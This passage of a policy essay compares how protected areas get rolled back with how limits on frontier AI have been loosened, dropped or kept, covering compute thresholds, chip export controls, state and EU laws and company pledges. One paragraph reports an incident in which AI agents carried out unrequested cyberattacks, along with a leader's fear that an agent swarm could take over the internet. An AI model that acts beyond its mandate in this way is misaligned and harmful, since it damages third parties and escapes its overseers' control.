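Mascia also warned that such deals can do cumulative harm. Each one may look sensible because it gives up damaged land and keeps healthy forest. But if that forest is then cleared illegally, the same argument applies to it, and over time conservationists end up "chasing the last remnants of intact forests left on the map".

Outside Brazil, *Why do we lose protected areas?* (Symes, Rao and colleagues, 2016) examined 342 enacted rollbacks in 44 tropical and subtropical countries over 110 years. Larger protected areas were more likely to be rolled back, and size mattered more where many people lived nearby. The result held when the team allowed for the likelihood that rollbacks of small or remote parks go unrecorded.

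Both studies found that large areas are at greater risk, but they explain it differently. Keles and colleagues stress that large parks cost more to police, so an environment agency gives them up more readily. Symes and colleagues stress that a larger park contains more land and minerals that developers might want. In a passage quoted in Mongabay's *Large-sized protected areas at greater risk of losing protection* (2015), they add that roads and other infrastructure cost more to route around a larger park. The number of possible projects inside a large park may by itself explain the pattern, since one successful project is enough to produce a rollback.

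### Why survival alone may prove little

Lobbying also affects where governments put parks. Developers resist new parks on land they want, so governments tend to create them on remote or unprofitable land. This siting bias can make protected areas look successful, because they cover places that nobody was going to clear.

Researchers correct for this by comparing protected land with unprotected land that is similar in distance, slope, soil and so on. After this correction, the estimated effects are often small. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* cites an estimate that protection lowered forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon by an average of 2% from 2000 to 2008, with larger effects near cities and transport routes. For Costa Rica, the estimate is about 1% from 2000 to 2005.

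*Causal inference in conservation policy* finds that protection had no effect on deforestation in Manu and Pacaya Samiria, two large, remote parks in the Peruvian Amazon, and attributes this to a lack of outside pressure. In the region's Tingo María National Park, which is smaller and under more pressure, protection saved between 5.7 and 9 hectares of forest per square kilometre, or roughly 6–9% of the land.

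Siting bias distorts survival rates in the same way. Suppose that out of 100 parks, 80 are remote and 20 are next to roads, where people want to develop the land. Over 30 years, the government abolishes one remote park and ten roadside parks. The overall survival rate is 89%, but the rate for roadside parks is only 50%. A new roadside park's chance of surviving is probably closer to 50%.

Keles, Pfaff and Mascia applied similar reasoning to the effects of rollbacks, arguing that abolishing a park increases deforestation only if the park had faced pressure and blocked it. Remote parks face little pressure, and in unenforced parks people are already clearing the forest.

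They tested this with satellite data on randomly chosen points of land, each 30 metres across. About 147,000 of these points lay inside protected areas in 2008, and governments removed 3,369 of them from protection between 2009 and 2012. The researchers matched points that lost protection with points that kept it, based on earlier forest loss and features such as distance to roads. They then compared how much forest each group lost up to 2015.

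The rollbacks had no detectable effect in Roraima, where pressure was low. They had none in Pará either, where pressure was higher but governments had picked parks that were already doing worse than others.

In Rondônia, where pressure was highest, the parks that governments later reduced had lost 22.1% of their tree cover between 2001 and 2008, while the parks that kept their boundaries had lost 0.6%. Many of the reduced parks lost forest as fast as unprotected land both before and after the change. But some had been protecting their forest well, and in those the yearly chance that a given point would lose its forest rose by about 0.8 percentage points, a large increase for parks that had been losing almost nothing. (The paper gives the figure as 0.008%, but a coefficient of 0.008 on a yes-or-no outcome means 0.8 points.)

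The Rondônia figure calls for some caution. A comparison like this is reliable only if both groups were following the same trend before the rollback, and one of the study's joint tests of that condition fails for this group. The study also covers only a few years, and dams and roads can take longer to change a region. Elis Araújo, a co-author of an earlier study of the Amazon, pointed out in Mongabay's *Sharp jump in deforestation when Amazon parks lose protected status* (2014) that dams draw in migrants who then move into protected areas.

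Simpler comparisons can make rollbacks look more harmful. *Tropical deforestation and carbon emissions from protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement*, which covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malaysia and Peru, found that forests affected by rollbacks lost far more trees than protected forests and slightly more than forests that were never protected. Some of that difference is probably due to the rollbacks, and some is probably because governments tend to roll back protection where people already want to clear land.

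### A compute limit before anyone wants to cross it

A compute limit set above every existing training run is like a park that no road has reached. It forbids only what no one can do yet, so developers lose almost nothing at first and have little reason to spend money opposing it. This makes the limit easier to pass, but it also means that years in force with perfect compliance would not be evidence that the limit works.

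A remote park may stay remote for a century, but developers would probably reach a compute ceiling much sooner. If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps doubling about every six months, they would reach a ceiling set at a hundred times the compute of today's largest run in a little over three years. A year later, they would want to do runs four times as large as the ceiling allowed.

From then on, the opportunity cost would depend on how much more a larger model could earn than the best legal one, and on how much companies had already invested in the expectation of training larger models. It would rise as models become able to do more kinds of paid work.

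*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of the future spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

This total measures how much these companies have at stake, but it is not the cost of a compute limit. Data centres also run existing models for customers, which a ceiling on training would still allow. The unrelated items inflate the total further. But it covers only five companies, and leaves out chipmakers and specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

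A company that has built a data centre for very large training runs has a reason to oppose a limit on them. The money already spent should not affect its decision, but it can still earn a return on the data centre if the law allows those runs. A company with a 30-year lease must pay the rent either way. These commitments also give lenders, landlords and electricity suppliers a reason to oppose the limit, much as the mining claims inside Yosemite gave their owners a reason to want a smaller park.

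Share prices could give a closer estimate of the opportunity cost. If a legislature unexpectedly advances a compute limit and AI companies lose $200 billion in market value relative to the rest of the market that day, investors presumably expect the limit to cost those companies at least that much. The estimate would be too low if investors had partly expected the news, or doubted that the limit would last.

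### Predictions for AI limits

If the bargaining model describes AI limits as well as it describes parks, it should yield several predictions about which limits will come under pressure. A public log of proposed and enacted changes to AI limits would make it possible to check these predictions.

Attempts to raise or repeal a compute limit should be rare while the largest training runs are far below it and become common as those runs approach it. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so the attempts should become more frequent before any run reaches the limit. If companies lobby as hard on the first day as they do near the limit, either opportunity cost is not the main cause of the pressure or companies look further ahead than the model assumes.

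If two AI limits are equally burdensome, the one with known, unpunished violations should be more likely to be weakened than the well-enforced one. Supporters of repeal will probably cite the violations as a reason, as Rondônia's government did when it argued that deforested land did not need protection. If well-enforced limits turn out to be weakened more often, perhaps because they annoy more companies, the finding from Rondônia does not apply to AI.

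Broad limits will probably attract more challenges than narrow ones. A ceiling on all large training runs affects drug companies, armed forces and makers of consumer chatbots, and each may ask for an exemption. Most changes to broad limits are therefore likely to be exemptions rather than repeals.

Exemptions are likely to go to the most valuable activities, even when these are not the safest. In the Amazon, roads and the size of a protected area predicted rollbacks, but the number of unique species did not. A regulator could test this prediction by asking independent experts to rate the danger of each exempted activity and of comparable activities that stayed illegal.

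Finally, repeal should change developers' behaviour only if the limit was holding them back. If a government repeals a ceiling that developers had reached and obeyed, the largest training runs should grow quickly afterwards, but little should change if nobody had reached the ceiling or everyone had ignored it. The result would show whether the limit had constrained developers while it was in force.

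The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Keles and colleagues had more than 300 protected areas to compare. Governments have already loosened some AI rules, but there are far too few AI limits for a similar regression. For some years, the evidence will have to come from close study of individual cases.

### Where the model does not fit AI

Illegal clearing uses up a forest, so it leaves developers less to gain from a rollback. An illegal training run doesn't use anything up, so if one company secretly trains a model above the ceiling, the others have as much to gain from repeal as before, and perhaps more, because they now have a competitor to catch. Defenders of the limit may still become discouraged, since part of the harm they wanted to prevent has happened.

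In the AI version of the numerical example, the defenders' stake would fall from 90 to 27 while the developers' stake stayed near 100. With a fixed cost of 40 on each side, the developers would continue alone, whereas both sides would give up on the damaged forest. An AI limit may therefore be more vulnerable to early violations than a park is. This is a deduction from a modified model, and no one has tested it.

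The assumption of two opposing agencies is also too simple, even for Rondônia, where prosecutors blocked part of the state's plan. It also matters which agency runs a park. Herrera, Pfaff and Robalino (2019) found that in the Amazon's high-pressure region, federal protected areas and Indigenous lands reduced deforestation inside their borders more than state-run areas did. With AI, a single leading developer might take both sides, supporting a strict ceiling that stops its rivals from catching up and then opposing it once it wants to train a larger model itself.

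The model covers one country, so it leaves out rivalry between states. A government that fears a rival's AI would have another reason against keeping its own limit.

An AI limit also doesn't apply to a fixed site. The oil under a park cannot move, so a company that wants it has to change the law or break it. An AI developer may be able to train its model in another country, or reach the same capability with less compute. These options could reduce lobbying for repeal, because companies have alternatives, or increase it, because the government fears losing the industry. Even forest clearing can move to some extent. Herrera and colleagues found that in Pará, Indigenous lands raised deforestation nearby, while federal protected areas lowered it.

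The defenders' loss is also much harder to estimate for AI. Nearby unprotected land gives a fair idea of what would happen to a forest without the park. No similar comparison exists for an AI system that nobody has built, and well-informed people disagree enormously about the danger. A legislator who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see little reason to defend a compute limit, even if every developer has obeyed it.

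## What has happened so far to limits on frontier AI

A log of limits on frontier AI, like those conservation researchers keep of rollbacks of protected areas, would have about a dozen entries, even counting disclosure duties, export controls and company pledges. Governments and companies have already loosened, delayed or dropped more than half of these limits.

### American executive rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found.

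President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under 15 months after it was issued. The White House called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and said they would stifle innovation. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finished it.

This case fits poorly with the prediction that attempts at repeal stay rare until training runs approach a threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the largest known model when Biden signed the order, used about a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so the order required little of developers beyond paperwork. Runs had grown a good deal by January 2025, but the Republican Party had already promised repeal in its July 2024 platform. A change of party seems to have mattered more than the burden on developers.

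The AI diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American AI chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy hardly any, and most other countries faced caps. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

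Controls on chip sales to China date from October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. By July, the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, according to the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

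In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department, whose default had been to refuse licences for chips of this class, began to judge applications case by case. Exporters may send China no more than half the volume they sell in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first. The rule did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

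The chip controls fit the bargaining model much better than the executive order does, because they had a large, visible opportunity cost that fell mainly on one company. The revenue share adds an incentive that the model leaves out. A government that takes a quarter of each sale has its own financial reason to let the sales continue, as a parks ministry would if it collected royalties from a mine.

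### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since August 2025, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has had to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers that breach these duties in August 2026. Lawmakers have not changed the threshold since they first set it, so the duties cover more models each year as training runs grow.

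The same Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. That November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Although the delay weakened the Act, the same deal strengthened it by adding a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

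A tally of repeals would not include a delay like this, because the duties remain in the law even though nobody has to follow them for 16 months.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

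New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in early 2026, dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and replaced most of the text with duties modelled on California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. PADDDtracker dates legal changes by when they are signed, so by its criterion New York would have created a protection and downgraded it within a few months.

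A federal law could still override both state laws, which would be a systemic rollback. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The argument was still going on a year later, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

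On 3 November 2026, voters approved the newest legal limits. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that month that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

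These votes restrict where companies can build, and a company that loses in one town can try the next. But they may be harder to reverse than a reporting rule. The people who voted for them live nearby and would notice construction starting, while hardly anyone would notice if a developer stopped filing reports.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the company pledge closest to a moratorium. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic removed the pledge after 29 months, on 24 February 2026, having never announced a pause under it.

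Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reasons were that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk, and commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

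Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had read a draft. He told TIME that he understood the decision but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that the organisers cited the February decision.

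Kaplan's argument does point to a weakness in any pledge by a single company. If rivals carry on, the company that stops bears the whole loss, and the public gets only part of the benefit. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The difference by 2026 was how much it would lose by pausing, and perhaps how likely a pause was.

### What company leaders promised in September 2026

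Seven months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

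Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one of them. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps, which depended on others, were common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

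Other leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records their responses. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

Of the three, only Altman added a specific promise. He called the evaluator proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". The only firm promises were by two companies to admit inspectors. Many people took the statements as a promise to slow down, but nobody named a maximum speed, a compute ceiling or a date.

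Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request that the US government exempt leading developers from antitrust law so they could coordinate. Gomez thought a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory, but the coordination it required was "highly unrealistic".

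Amodei accepted a limit on his proposal, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them. He was applying to countries the argument that Anthropic had made in February about its rivals.

### What the companies did next

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed that frontier model developers should have internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*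 (2026) that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

The accord committed Google and xAI in writing, which the posts of 12 September had not done, but it has no provision on the pace of development. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

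Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise on evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding helps in judging how urgent a limit is.

OpenAI's version appears narrower than the one Altman promised. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot falls short of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting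 the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If he is right, OpenAI replaced a stronger promise with a weaker one within about two months. The company may still widen access after the pilot.

Anthropic took two further steps on 30 November, which Amodei described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had put off pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

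The waiting period is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. It will delay progress by less than 14 days per model, even if AI makes research a hundred times faster. If AI doubles the speed of research, two weeks without any AI help would set Anthropic back one week. The actual delay would be shorter, because its researchers can still use the previous model during that time.

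Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude for AI to reach the level that worries him. On that assumption, the waiting periods would add at most 84 days.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training is more substantial. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work was not far enough along by January. The Straits Times reported that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

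Anthropic postponed a training run for safety reasons nine months after it stopped promising to do so. A company can evidently delay training without a standing commitment. But rivals and governments could not have counted on the delay, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Voluntary, executive and statutory limits compared

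The table gives the position in early December 2026. The last column measures the time from the start date shown to the first loosening.

| Limit | Kind | Start | What happened, and who did it | Time to loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 10²⁶ FLOP | Executive | October 2023 | Ended by Trump | 15 months |
| US AI diffusion rule | Executive | January 2025 | Dropped by the Commerce Department before companies had to comply | 4 months |
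| Licence requirement for H20 sales to China | Executive | April 2025 | Loosened by the Trump administration | 3 months |
| Near-ban on sales of H200-class chips to China | Executive | October 2022 | Loosened by the Trump administration | 39 months |
| EU duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Statute | August 2025 | Kept, with fines possible since August 2026 | None so far |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | August 2024 | Delayed by EU lawmakers | 21 months |
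| California's SB 53 | Statute | September 2025 | Kept | None so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | December 2025 | Narrowed by the legislature before taking effect | About 3 months |
| Local data-centre measures | Ballot | November 2026 | New | None so far |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Voluntary | September 2023 | Dropped by Anthropic | 29 months |
| Evaluator pledges | Voluntary | September 2026 | Under way at Anthropic, arguably narrowed by OpenAI | Disputed |
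| White House accord | Voluntary | September 2026 | In place | None so far |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary | November 2026 | New | None so far |

Statutes have held up better than executive limits so far, but most of them are young. All four executive limits were loosened or ended, while two of the four statutes are intact and none has been repealed. The executive order lasted nearly 15 months, and SB 53 has been in force for only 11. Of the laws in the table that have taken effect and remain intact, only the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP duties have lasted longer than the order did.

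The executive limits also faced a harder test than the state laws. Two of them ended within four months of a change of president, while California and New York still have the governors who signed their laws. The same administration imposed and then relaxed the H20 licence requirement, so an executive limit can be short-lived even without a change of government.

A limit's survival may depend as much on what it forbids as on its legal form. The statutes that remain intact mostly require developers to disclose information, which burdens them little. Limits that would have stopped companies from training or releasing models or selling chips have been dropped or loosened more often. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the US government allowed sales of stronger chips to China. The bargaining model would predict this, but the 2023 executive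 order is an exception, because it required only disclosure and was still revoked early.

These thirteen entries were chosen by hand, so they cannot be used to estimate how often limits fail. They include the cases that made news, and a dropped pledge makes more news than one a company keeps. Several are also related, since one administration made most of the American changes. The entries can still show that a particular kind of failure is possible, such as a rule ending before anyone had to obey it. In none of them did a capability limit end because somebody had shown that the danger had passed.

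Several entries could change in January 2027. New York's law takes effect on the first of the month, Newsom leaves office a few days later, and Anthropic must decide whether to start its delayed training run.

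## Choosing who can undo a national limit, and how

Laws on frontier AI have outlasted executive orders so far, but most of these laws are too recent for that to be good evidence of durability. Conservation has a longer record. Governments have protected land by presidential proclamation, ordinary law, constitutional clause and private property right, and in each case someone later wanted the resources on or under the land. These legal forms differ mainly in who must consent to a rollback.

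### Presidential proclamations

The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a US president make federal land a national monument by signing a proclamation, without a vote in Congress. The Act does not say whether a later president can take the protection away.

President Obama created Bears Ears National Monument in December 2016. Trump cut it in 2017, Biden restored it in 2021, and Trump cut it again in 2026, so it has had its full boundaries for a little under six of its ten years.

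Its neighbour Grand Staircase-Escalante lasted longer, going 21 years before a president shrank it. President Clinton created it in 1996, partly to prevent coal mining on the Kaiparowits Plateau, according to the White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026). *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante* (Knox, 2026) reports that Trump cut it from about 1.87 million acres to about 1 million in 2017 and, after Biden restored it, to about 182,000 in 2026. Presidents had the same powers under the Antiquities Act throughout, so the monument seems to have stayed intact for its first two decades because they chose not to test those powers.

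In May 2025 the Justice Department told the White House that presidents may shrink or revoke national monuments. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revocation of Prior Monument Designations* (2025) argues that the "monument" is the ruin or rock formation itself, and that the surrounding land is only a reserve for protecting it. On this reading, a president who decides that an object never deserved protection, or no longer does, can also remove protection from its land. The opinion disavows a 1938 attorney general's opinion that people had long cited as proof that monuments were permanent.

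A good deal of history supports the government's position. President Taft cut the Navajo monument from 160 square miles to 360 acres in 1912, and President Wilson removed about half of the Mount Olympus monument in 1915 to allow logging and a railway. But *Revoking Monuments* (2025), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that every such reduction except Trump's came before 1976. That year Congress passed a law to take back control of public land from the executive, and some of the legislative record suggests that Congress specifically meant to limit presidents' power to shrink monuments.

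The opinion also suggests that presidents must have the power because Congress can't effectively use it. Justin Pidot disputes this in the Yale Journal on Regulation, noting that Congress has removed land from Grand Staircase-Escalante twice and changed the management of 13 monuments in Alaska.

Opponents of the cuts first sued in 2017, and the courts have still not settled whether a president can shrink a monument. The judge paused the cases when Biden restored the boundaries, then reopened the cases on 13 October 2026. She has also ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before anyone disturbs the ground. Five tribes filed two more lawsuits on 18 November, according to *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments* (Abourezk, 2026). Their lawyers argue that only Congress can revoke a monument.

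The excluded land opened to new mining claims in September, and people have already filed some. If a future president restores Bears Ears again, claims that are valid by then will probably survive, because monument proclamations normally respect existing rights.

About 46,000 acres of Bears Ears are also part of the Dark Canyon Wilderness, which Congress created in 1984, and another 381,000 are wilderness study areas, which the government must by law keep suitable for wilderness designation. The White House cites these protections as a reason the land did not need monument status. Trump could remove this land, nearly a third of the monument, but doing so would not open it to ordinary development, because its remaining protection came from Congress.

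### The Arctic refuge and the budget law

The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska had that stronger kind of protection. A 1980 law banned oil and gas activity there unless Congress authorised it. Government geologists estimate that the refuge's coastal plain holds 7.7 billion barrels of recoverable oil, slightly more than the United States used in 2025.

To lift the ban, supporters of drilling needed the House, the Senate and the president to agree (or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto). In 1995 Congress put drilling into a budget bill, and President Clinton vetoed the bill. In 2005 supporters attached a drilling provision to a defence spending bill but fell four short of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. Over 30 years, 114 proposals failed.

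Congress approved drilling in December 2017 as part of a tax law. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, and they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate vote was 51 to 48.

The oil's value kept the proposals coming for decades, but one succeeded only when everyone whose consent it needed supported it. High oil prices do not explain the timing, since oil averaged a little over $50 a barrel in 2017, about half its price in 2011–2013.

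Companies have shown little interest since. The Congressional Research Service's *Arctic National Wildlife Refuge* (2026) describes three lease sales:

| Sale | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1.1 million acres offered | $14.4 million in high bids. A state agency took seven leases, and two companies later gave theirs up |
| January 2025 | 400,000 acres offered, with stricter environmental rules | No bids |
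| June 2026 | 689,000 acres offered, under the older rules | $3.7 million in high bids on 72,000 acres, from the state agency and one company |

Bohrer (2026) reports in *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* that nobody was drilling in the refuge at the time of the latest sale. Three lawsuits against the leasing programme went before a federal judge on 29 October. Alaska News' *Federal judge hears bid Thursday to throw out Arctic refuge oil leasing* (2026) describes Indigenous communities on both sides. The Gwich'in, who depend on a caribou herd that they say gives birth on the plain, are suing to stop leasing. Kaktovik, the only village inside the refuge, is defending leasing because its leaders want the income.

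The 2017 law also made the rollback hard to undo. Biden opposed drilling, but the law required a second lease sale, so his administration held one on the least generous terms allowed. It had cancelled the state agency's leases in 2023, but a court reinstated them in March 2025 because the government had cancelled them without first getting a court order. In July 2025, Congress required at least four more sales.

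Congress then overrode the stricter terms. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that in December 2025 Trump signed a resolution cancelling the 2024 decision that had set them. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it strike down an agency's rule by simple majority and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one without a new law. A statute that binds later governments opposed to its aims can therefore protect drilling as well as caribou.

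### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The refuge's record of one success in 115 attempts suggests that each attempt had roughly a 1 in 115 chance of succeeding. If every attempt has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, a protection survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At that rate, the probability of surviving 114 attempts is (114/115)¹¹⁴, or about 37%.

So a protection with a better than 99% chance of surviving each attempt to undo it can still have only a 37% chance of surviving 114 attempts. Its chance of survival would drop to half after about 80. For a 90% chance of surviving all 114, each attempt could have only about a 1 in 1,080 chance of success. Halving the number of attempts helps almost exactly as much as halving the chance that each one succeeds, and either would raise the survival rate from 37% to about 61%.

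The 1-in-115 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single success. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 4,500. The refuge is also famous partly because its protection fell, and a similar law that survived 200 attempts might get less attention.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Most of the 114 proposals probably had almost no chance of passing, because a president or a Senate minority was ready to block them. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency at once for only about five of those 30 years. Suppose drilling had a one-in-five chance of being approved in each of those five years and no chance in the others. The ban's chance of surviving all five would then be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is close to the first answer.

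The two versions lead to different advice, though. If every attempt is equally dangerous, defenders should reduce the number of attempts. If nearly all the danger comes in a few years, they should prepare for those years, and a long run of easy victories is poor evidence that the protection is safe.

### New York's "forever wild" clause

New York tried the same protection first as a law and then as part of its constitution. In 1885 the legislature created a forest preserve in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains, to be "forever kept as wild forest lands". Within eight years, it passed another law allowing the state to sell timber from the preserve. In 1894 a convention wrote the protection into the state constitution and added a ban on selling, removing or destroying the timber.

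To change the clause, a majority in both houses of the legislature must approve an amendment, the next elected legislature must approve it again, and the state's voters must then accept it in a referendum. The governor has no veto.

The clause is still in force after more than 130 years, and the preserve has grown from about 681,000 acres to nearly 3 million. Voters have approved about twenty amendments. Some were large, such as the 1913 amendment that allowed reservoirs on up to 3% of the preserve. Most were for a particular place and purpose, such as ski trails on Whiteface Mountain, a motorway or a village's water supply. In 2013 voters narrowly agreed to let a mining company extend its pit onto 200 acres in exchange for other land. In 2025 they allowed more sports facilities at an Olympic site, on condition that the state add 2,500 acres to the preserve.

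The legislature twice approved an amendment to allow a dam at Panther Mountain, but in 1955 more than two-thirds of those voting rejected it. Under ordinary law, the legislature's approval and the governor's signature would have been enough to allow the dam.

The clause also lets citizens sue over violations with a court's permission. In 2021 New York's highest court stopped the state from building 27 miles of wide snowmobile trails, which would have required cutting down thousands of trees. The state's conservation department had decided that the clause allowed the trails, and nobody had proposed changing it.

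This history is better evidence than a comparison between two different parks, because the land and most of the wording stayed the same while the legal form changed. But it is only one case, and the clause had powerful supporters from the start, including business interests that wanted the forests to keep water flowing to the Erie Canal and the Hudson. Tourism later gave many residents a reason to keep the trees standing.

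### Brazil's one-way rule

A country can entrench a protection without a referendum. In Brazil, a president or governor can create a protected area by decree, but the 1988 constitution allows only a law to change or abolish one. This makes protection easier to give than to take away, the reverse of the problem at Bears Ears.

Brazilian presidents could get around this by issuing a provisional measure, which has the force of law immediately but lapses after a few months unless Congress approves it. In January 2012 President Dilma Rousseff used one to change the boundaries of seven protected areas in the Amazon, mainly to make room for hydroelectric dams. In June, Congress turned the measure into law.

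The Supreme Court ruled in April 2018 that a provisional measure cannot reduce a protected area, even if Congress later approves it. A provisional measure takes effect before Congress debates it, so builders can clear the land before legislators decide whether to allow it. But the court left the 2012 reductions to the seven parks in place, because people had already acted on them.

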